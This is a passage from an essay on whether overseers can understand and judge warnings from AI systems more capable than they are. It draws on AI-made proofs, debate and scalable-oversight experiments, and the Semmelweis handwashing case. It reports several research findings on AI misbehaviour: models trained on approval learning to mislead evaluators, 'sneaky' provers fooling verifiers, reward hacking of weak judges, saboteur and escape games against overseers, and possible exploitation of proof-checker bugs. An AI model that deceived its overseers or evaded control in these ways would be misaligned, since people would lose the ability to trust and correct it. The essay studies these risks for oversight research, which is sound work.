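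The "lack" result also shows that two AI systems can agree on a term that people would misread, so overseers may misunderstand a warning even after a second AI has confirmed its wording. But not every odd word has a hidden meaning. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained the word "~kidmode" to produce answers suitable for schoolchildren. When they asked the model to describe such answers, it sometimes wrote "poornessily", which they suspect was a failed attempt to write "~kidmode".

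Most of these words taught a model concepts people already understood, such as brevity or flattery. Exceptions include a word for answers that a stronger model would find more probable. But the experiments measured how models, not people, respond to the words. To find out whether people can learn a machine's concept this way, researchers would have to teach people a word for it and test whether they can use it correctly in new cases.

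### A new concept, or better play?

The experiments with human learners have complementary weaknesses.

| Evidence | New cases without help? | Comparison | What people learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Yes | The same players beforehand | Unfamiliar combinations of known chess ideas |
| Go after 2017 | Partly, in real games | Players without access | Better moves, perhaps by copying |
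| Brinkmann and colleagues | Yes | Groups without machines | A strategy that many could explain |
| Muggleton and colleagues | Yes | Learning from examples alone | A relation defined in familiar terms |

Brinkmann and colleagues provide the best evidence that people learned from a machine, but what people learned was the closest to existing human ideas. The chess concepts are better candidates for ideas that no human had, but the evidence that people learned them is weaker. None of these studies shows people acquiring a concept they could not have built from ones they already had, the way children acquire whole numbers in Carey's account. People can still benefit from a warning without such a concept if a new combination of old ones is enough.

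A stronger experiment would begin with machine concepts that experts could not apply even after reading the best available descriptions in familiar terms. One group would study examples of these concepts, while another spent equally long on unrelated examples from the same machine. Both groups would then take a test on cases where the new concept and the nearest familiar one lead to different answers. The experiment would include some concepts that had failed the AI teaching test, to find out whether that test predicts what people can learn.

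Studies of people working with AI have rarely given them much chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the correct answers as they worked. When the AI explained its advice but participants never learned the correct answers, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.3 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and answers, the combination tended to do better, though that estimate is uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the results. The pattern still suggests that an explanation can do harm when people can't find out that it is wrong.

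Chess players can discover this by playing on from the position, and the network players could add up their points. Mathematicians studying AI-made proofs can check each step before they understand the idea behind the proof.

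## The record of AI-made proofs in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were in much the same position as overseers. AI systems gave them proofs of statements that people had failed to prove for decades, and they had to decide which to accept and what they could learn from them. The proofs were not warnings, but any of the four obstacles could have kept mathematicians from understanding them.

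### A proof that specialists unpacked

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + … to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> primes below 10<sup>20</sup>, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives that number to within 20 billion. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows zeros elsewhere, provided their real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

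On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-made proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, along with hundreds of other results. Specialists had worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had also found unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas.

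These readers were unusually well prepared because the proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and another number theorist, Maksym Radziwiłł, had pioneered. Experts would probably take longer with a proof if none of them had helped develop its techniques.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. For example, to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, an author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The author then rearranges the sum of two such numbers, k + k and m + m, as (k + m) + (k + m), which fits the definition. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, confirms that every step follows by a permitted rule from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Interactive proofs instead save the checker work by testing random points.

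The kernel can't check whether a definition means what readers think it means. An author who defined "even" to cover every number could prove that 7 is even. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a program called a comparator that looks for this sort of trick.

The kernel may also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried a system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. As a precaution, mathematicians run important proofs through several checkers written by different people. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

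### Certified before anyone could explain it

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean code and a four-page note that did not contain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

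Certification took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that people confirmed:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reported success.
3. The theorem that the code proves is identical to that statement.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several independent checkers.

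The first point rested on people's earlier work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Such statements are easy to get wrong. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, where the sum is infinite, but Lean assigns it one, and an early version of the statement depended on that value. Fukui explains that if the value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false, because the real part of s = 1 is not 1/2. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

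Alpöge therefore could not have chosen a convenient version of the question. Overseers could protect themselves similarly by writing down what counts as harm before a system tells them whether a plan is harmful.

### From 17 million lines to a lecture

Alpöge had written that a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. The true length was about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bet that most of them would turn out to be unnecessary.

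By 25 November, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/154 the length of the original. A 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function also appeared, but its central inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Three days after the certification, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, partly to produce a proof that people could read.

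Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, then gave a version for Dirichlet L-functions that runs to about 700 pages. It follows a shortened arrangement of Alpöge's argument but relies only on results from the existing mathematical literature, not on the Lean code. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose one of these functions had a zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2. A certain weighted count of primes would then keep exceeding its expected value by more than a set amount.
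2. From a large family of highly symmetric functions, construct a volume whose size depends on this excess, R.
3. One argument puts a ceiling on the volume, and the ceiling falls as R grows. Another argument puts a floor under it.
4. If R were too large, the ceiling would be below the floor. So R must be small, and there can be no such zero. A symmetry of the functions then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

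If we treat two nearly equal dimensions in Liu's inequality as equal, the floor and ceiling give

A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I, and therefore R ≤ (4L + 2I)/m.

Here A is a term common to both bounds, L and I are error terms, and m is the length of a chain of steps in the construction. A longer chain forces R to be smaller. For counting primes up to x, a chain of about √x steps gives the accuracy that the hypothesis requires. According to Fukui, Alpöge wrote in a note that Claude proposed that length. Claude's decisive idea was surprising, but it was a choice of size for a kind of object that number theorists already knew.

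This outline describes the mechanism only crudely, and someone who has read nothing else could not say which other functions the method works for. Specialists soon extended the result to the zeta functions of many larger number systems. Liu and a group called AxiomMath independently released preprints doing so on 29 November, using substantially different methods. This would count as passing a transfer test if people had done it alone, but Liu acknowledges that AI systems helped with the reasoning in the written proof as well as the drafting. If they also helped with the extension, it doesn't show how much a person had understood.

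By 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne could give a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Most of them probably still don't know some of the concepts in the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. So a concept can be unfamiliar to nearly all mathematicians even though some of their colleagues know it well.

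### Two proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with the velocity becoming infinite at some point. On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof that it can. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it.

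Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem with machine assistance. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao by phone in half an hour. Both efforts built on earlier human work, so the difference is probably due less to the subject than to Buckmaster, who understood the argument and could answer questions. The comparison is rough because few listeners are as capable as Tao, and hearing the main ideas is not the same as checking a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

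According to *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026), OpenAI proved that the flow breaks down under a smooth external force. Someone who read only the headline might wrongly conclude that the proof covers a fluid with no external force. Cosme Llópez also notes that some of the formal proofs OpenAI released in October appear to establish less than the accompanying papers claim. A proof checker cannot prevent this kind of error because it does not compare the formal proof with the paper.

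### Generating, verifying and digesting

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) separates several tasks that mathematicians used to treat as one. Someone has to generate a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it by accepting the result and using it in their own work. The slowest stage is getting the result into textbooks in its most natural form. AI has greatly accelerated generation and verification, so Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them, which he calls "proof indigestion".

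Part of the trouble is how AI systems write. Tao finds their grammar nearly flawless, but they often dwell on trivial steps and rush or even obscure the new ones. More polish could make this worse. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. If every step reads equally smoothly, overseers may not notice the one that most needs their attention.

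Tao quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who thought mathematicians succeed when their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had achieved little when it was first known to be correct.

### Is an unread proof knowledge?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof justifies belief because people can understand and share it. In principle, anyone can go through an ordinary proof without taking another person's word for anything. Radziwiłł objected on the day of the release that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the Lean code does not answer. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) distinguishes knowing that a theorem is true from knowing why. If a machine had produced an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians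 would have known the theorem was true but still have had to discover the ideas that made the human proof important.

Fukui replies that the truth of the Riemann hypothesis is settled and that an "understanding debt" remains. Mathematicians need to understand the proof to apply its method to other problems, but not to establish that the theorem is true. Someone who runs the checker doesn't have to take Alpöge's word for it either. They do have to trust some software and a library of definitions, but they can inspect both.

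A proof that people can read may also be less reliable than one they can't. On the day of Alpöge's release, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

I agree with Fukui about truth and with the critics about what people want from mathematics. Someone who only needs to use a theorem doesn't have to understand its proof. For example, a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The test takes about four million simple trials for a 617-digit number. A programmer can now rely on it without knowing about Liu's floor and ceiling, but that programmer could not say whether a similar shortcut works for some other problem.

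People can also test part of an argument without following all of it. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, tested part of a difficult human proof about disordered chains of quantum particles. The proof repeatedly transforms the equations for a chain and guarantees a minimum probability that this procedure succeeds. They ran the procedure by computer for chains of up to 32 particles. In the cases they could compare, it succeeded between a million and ten million times more often than the proof guaranteed. Their calculation does not verify the proof for longer chains, but it shows the mechanism working in short ones, and they suggest similar tests for AI-made proofs. Overseers could likewise simulate a small version of the mechanism that a warning describes.

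### Looking for a closed concept

The obstacles mathematicians have reported so far are length, poor exposition and the number of specialised fields involved. None of the three cases has involved a concept that specialists tried and failed to learn. The quasi-Riemann proof needed no new concepts, and Liu's version of the Riemann proof relies on published results.

Gamburd expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could fathom in a lifetime. He attributes this to strange architecture, enormous numbers of cases and tangled connections. Only strange architecture might involve a closed concept, and he offers no example. He also quotes a 2022 essay by the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh. Venkatesh imagined machines changing mathematics so much that a mathematician of today and one of the near future could hardly understand each other, "at least without a great effort", which would be incommensurability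 rather than closure.

A closed concept would be hard to recognise in a Lean proof. Every term has a definition that leads back to the axioms, so readers can always look up what it means, but they might never see why anyone would define it that way or be able to use it in a new case. Closure would become a plausible explanation only after specialists had failed at this for years despite good teaching, and they have had the Riemann proof for about two weeks.

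The sample is also biased towards concepts people already have. Humans posed all three problems, and the systems that solved them had learned from human mathematics. Peter Sarnak, a number theorist, has proposed a test that would remove the second source of bias. Researchers would give a prover no outside data or theory and ask it to determine the truth of the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep statement in number theory that people have proved. Sarnak predicts that the prover would fail. If it succeeded, its proof would be a much better place to look for concepts that no human has.

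The record therefore gives moderate support to the view that people can understand a system's concepts even when those concepts are new to them, at least when the system is answering human questions. It is weaker evidence about warnings, because mathematicians could take their time once the checker had settled whether the theorem was true. Most warnings about the world have no such checker, since no proof can show that its equations describe reality. Without a checker, people have to judge the system's evidence and arguments themselves, and several experiments have measured how well they do this when the system knows more than they do.

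## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems

In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question, and the researchers know which is right. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, lacks some information or skill that a stronger system has. The researchers compare how often the judge is right with and without the system's help. In a debate, two copies of the system argue for opposite answers. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argues for one answer, which the researchers usually pick at random, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. In an early experiment without assigned sides, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant did alone and than they did without it.

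### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. The debaters had the whole story and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. After three rounds of argument, the judge chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

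| Help | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed about 60% of the gap for model judges. Khan and colleagues also had the models write several arguments and keep the most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

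These judges did not have the text, but they had all the concepts they needed to understand it. They were like a family who had not heard that a bird died beside the charcoal, but who would understand if someone told them. The arguments may not have been what helped the judges most. A later paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), notes that in Khan's results, genuine quotations alone seemed to help judges more than quotations and arguments together.

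### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, including some in mathematics, logic and science. When only the debaters could see an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges did even better when they read the article themselves.

Debate helped much less when no information was withheld from the judges. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear improvement (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate. These results fit Irving and Askell's suggestion, repeated in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges with some minimum level of ability.

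The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in its opponent's argument. An overseer could likewise receive a correct warning, along with a correct reply to every objection, and still decide wrongly.

Newer models have produced better results. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.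 In one of those three pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%.

The critic helped by giving the judge something to check, such as an input on which a program fails. A judge can work through that input without knowing how to write a correct program. In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Extra rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect in any pair. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a warning should point to a specific case the overseers can test, and that they should test it.

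### Debates before human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI adviser. The AI systems had reference sources to cite.

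Those averages don't show how often the single adviser changed judges' minds. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. A judge's change of mind was therefore only weak evidence that the adviser was right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even after a debate, people chose wrongly more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

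Carro and colleagues also ran something close to a transfer test, in which judges read a debate on one claim and answered a question about a different matter. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s, and be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carried over, because these judges ended up about as accurate as those questioned on the debated claim, but the margin of error is too wide to tell. Even a clear gain would have shown only that people had learned a fact and drawn a conclusion from it, since they already knew what a commercial flight was.

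Overseers could do somewhat better in groups. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Judgements that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence were correct 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of the total.

Replacing the people with AI judges did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small Gemma model's accuracy from 72% to 48%.

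### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They modelled it as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it. Each AI model gets one rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H, on the scale that chess players use:

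P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so Engels and colleagues also modelled how that skill depends on general ability, which they took from a public ranking based on people's votes. In their model, skill is very low until general ability reaches a threshold. It then rises linearly with general ability and levels off once players cannot improve, as happens in noughts and crosses.

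The study used four games. In Mafia, villagers look for a killer among them. In debate, a judge looks for the truth. In the third game, inspectors look for a fault that a saboteur model has deliberately hidden in a program, and in the fourth, an overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story. Extra ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors in the program game, but helped the judge more than the debaters in debate.

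A weak Guard might also oversee a slightly stronger system, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. The overseer must control a system 800 points more capable.

- With a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time.
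- With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. All four must succeed, so the chain works 33% of the time.
- With eight steps, each Guard succeeds 85% of the time, but the chain works only 27% of the time.

If Guards started with no advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, a single step would be best and would succeed only 1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the ratings from their four games. For a system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 9.4% of the time in the escape story, 10.0% with the sabotaged programs, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The estimated success rate generally fell further as the gap grew.

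The exact percentages deserve little weight because the games were simple, the models were instructed to deceive, and the calculation treats each step as independent, although a system that fools one Guard might also corrupt the next. But in other settings too, a process that depends on many steps in a row becomes unreliable, even if each step is fairly reliable.

Another limitation of a chain is that it can deliver a verdict on a warning without an explanation. The people at the bottom may have good reason to trust the system just above them and still understand nothing of what the system at the top has discovered.

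### Splitting a question into parts

Researchers can divide a hard question into easier ones instead of adding overseers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI model split each question into about nine parts, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts where its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model then assembled a final answer.

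They tested this on questions where the model had been least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science and did not change on three tests of spotting deception. The whole comparison used 122 questions from eight sources, so each of these figures could change a lot with more data.

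The model failed on deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might have been behaving suspiciously while it offered gardening advice, the model split the gardening advice into parts. None of the parts covered whether the AI was being deceptive, so people could answer every part correctly without addressing that question.

A missing concept could cause the same failure. A family that divided "Is this room safe?" into "Is there any smoke?" and "Have the flames gone out?" might answer both parts correctly and still die of carbon monoxide poisoning. Whoever splits the question needs to know which parts matter, and that may require the concept the overseers lack. If the overseers let the system split the question, they have to trust it not to hide a false step among parts too hard to check, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn.

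Even when a claim is split sensibly, each part needs good evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting real-world claims into smaller ones helped when each smaller claim came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. With only general evidence and unreliable verdicts, splitting could make no difference or do harm.

### Convincing the judge

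All these experiments measure how often judges reach the correct verdict, which a judge can do by trusting the right speaker without understanding the argument. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could have been chance. People were mostly adopting the AI's correct answers and rarely catching its mistakes.

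*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. An overseer who receives dozens of facts in a minute has no time to check them, and may not notice what they have failed to understand, since people tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism.

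*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) finds that models trained to earn people's approval can learn to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers, so approval can rise even when correctness doesn't. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. When these models answered questions, their explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators said they were unsure. A system trained only to be right might therefore give true warnings that people don't believe.

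### Training models to be checkable

Developers could instead reward reasoning that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They also trained "helpful" models to write correct solutions that the small models would accept, and "sneaky" models to write incorrect solutions that would fool them. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful solutions and worse at checking the sneaky ones. The method can make honest reasoning easier to follow, but overseers may not know which kind of model wrote a solution, so they cannot infer that a clear solution is honest.

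More recently, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the verdicts grew more favourable while the solutions got worse. Training a critic along with the solver kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model rewarded for correct answers.

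In early trials, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Many of the solutions were probably right, so the critic had in effect learned to give false warnings. The researchers solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit may cut out detail the judge needs. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. If developers reward a system whenever overseers heed its warnings, they should expect it to learn to give convincing warnings whether or not there is any danger.

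### Teaching the judge a missing concept

None of these experiments tests whether a system can teach judges a concept they lack and whether the judges can then assess the system's warnings for themselves. The judges lacked a text, some facts or the skill to solve a problem, and nearly all of them judged only the question they had just heard about.

Researchers could use a simulated factory in which accidents depend on a quantity they have invented. No participant would know the concept beforehand, but the researchers would know which warnings were true. The experiment could run as follows:

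1. All the judges assess some warnings without help.
2. One group reads debates about further warnings. A second group spends the same time learning the concept from the system, by predicting what will happen in the factory and getting corrections. A third practises on the factory without the system.
3. All the judges assess new warnings without help. Some are false, and in some cases the nearest familiar concept, such as pressure, gives the wrong answer.

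If the debate group judged well during the debates but judged the new warnings no better than the third group did, the debates would have helped people reach verdicts without teaching them the concept. If the second group did best on the new warnings, its members would have learned something they could use without the system.

The system should also teach some judges a slightly false version of the concept, which works in every practice case but hides one type of accident. Like Jan, who counts correctly up to nine, these judges would have no reason to suspect a problem. If they felt as confident as the judges who had learned the true version, overseers could not rely on their own sense of having understood and would need test cases that the system had not chosen.

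People can already understand any concept that researchers invent, so this experiment could not show whether any machine concept is beyond human understanding. But it would separate a judge's ability to choose the right speaker from the ability to know what to do when nobody is speaking, which the judge's accuracy in a debate cannot do.

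## What an overseer can do with a warning it cannot follow

Overseers may have to act on a warning before anyone can teach them the concept behind it. In 1847, a colleague warned doctors in Vienna that they were carrying a fatal disease to their patients. The doctors had to decide whether to act before anyone had the germ theory that explains how the disease spread.

### Semmelweis and the two clinics

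Ignaz Semmelweis was an assistant physician at Vienna's General Hospital, where many women died of childbed fever, an infection after childbirth. From 1840 the hospital's First Clinic trained doctors and its Second Clinic trained midwives. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates from Semmelweis's records. Between July 1840 and October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women in the First Clinic died, or about 11%. The rate in the Second Clinic stayed at around 3 to 4%, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*.

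In March 1847 a professor named Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the autopsy room to the ward. Midwives did no autopsies. In mid-May he had the First Clinic's staff start washing their hands in a chlorine solution. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) gives the rates for the rest of that year and for 1848.

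| Period | Deaths, First Clinic | Deaths, Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Before washing | 11.3% | about 3–4% |
| June to December 1847 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The First Clinic had often moved sick women to other wards, and the records missed the deaths that happened there. But Stang and colleagues calculate that such transfers would have had to hide about 360 deaths in 1848 to account for the improvement since 1846. The clinic recorded only 45 deaths in 1848.

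### Why his colleagues resisted

Historians disagree about why most of Semmelweis's colleagues rejected his theory. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) argues that the main objection concerned the evidence. In 1850 an editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* accepted that deaths had fallen after handwashing began, but said the cause could be "a completely different circumstance", since epidemics come and go. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, objected on the same grounds.

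This was a reasonable worry. In 1841 alone, the monthly death rate in the First Clinic had ranged from under 1% to over 22%. It had also fallen to 4.9% from November 1846 to March 1847, before anyone was washing in chlorine. Semmelweis explained this fall by noting that another assistant, who rarely did autopsies, had been in charge for most of that time. Semmelweis did them regularly, and in April, his first full month back, the rate rose to 18.3%.

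Other doctors objected to the mechanism. Professor Levy in Copenhagen argued that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. He did not know that the matter was alive and could multiply. Stang and colleagues point out that accepting Semmelweis's account meant giving up the prevailing theories of bad air and cosmic influences with no new theory of disease to replace them.

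Lynøe and colleagues blame the early publication of the unimpressive results from 1847, and think pride mattered too. Doctors who believed Semmelweis would have had to admit that they had caused thousands of deaths and that midwives were safer. Stang and colleagues add that Semmelweis published late and insulted his critics, though *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls it a recent myth that his character was to blame. The objection about evidence has the best support because critics put it in writing at the time, whereas historians have to infer the role of pride.

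### Testing the consequence

Doctors could have tested Semmelweis's warning without settling any of this. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that he might have succeeded if he had treated the matter as a "black box", recording who washed and who died and leaving out the theory. The hospital was well suited to such a test because it assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived. This made the two groups roughly comparable, although healthier women tried to avoid the First Clinic, which had a bad reputation. The authorities had exchanged the two clinics' wards before Semmelweis arrived, and the high death rate had moved with the First Clinic, so the rooms were not the cause.

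Washing also took so little effort that it was worth doing even if there was only a small chance that Semmelweis was right. The First Clinic admitted about 265 women a month. About 30 of them would die at the earlier death rate, and about five at the rate after washing began. A doctor who gave Semmelweis only a 1% chance of being right should therefore have expected washing to save one life every four months. Some colleagues were easily persuaded. An 1852 journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his testimony "overwhelming". According to Lynøe and colleagues, many others adopted the washing without accepting the theory.

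But nobody could tell from the black box how far the instruction should extend. At first Semmelweis required staff to disinfect their hands only when they entered the ward, because he thought the danger came from corpses. In October 1847 the staff began their rounds with a woman who had an infected cancer of the womb. Kadar and Croft report that 11 of the 12 women examined after her developed childbed fever. Semmelweis then made the staff disinfect their hands before every examination. His crude theory of the mechanism had failed to transfer to this case because it gave no reason to fear infection from a living patient.

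### Taking an expert's word

Sometimes no test is available in time, and overseers have to decide whether to take the sender's word. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence:

1. The arguments the experts give, including how well they answer each other.
2. Whether other experts agree with them.
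3. How well-placed third parties rate them, for example by awarding qualifications.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Novices who can't follow an argument may still notice which speaker answers objections more readily, although Goldman warned that this may reflect only a practised manner. This cue is much less useful when the speaker is an AI far more capable than anyone judging it, because AI systems can answer any objection fluently and already out-persuade professional debaters. Their arguments are therefore useful mainly when they point to something the overseers can check.

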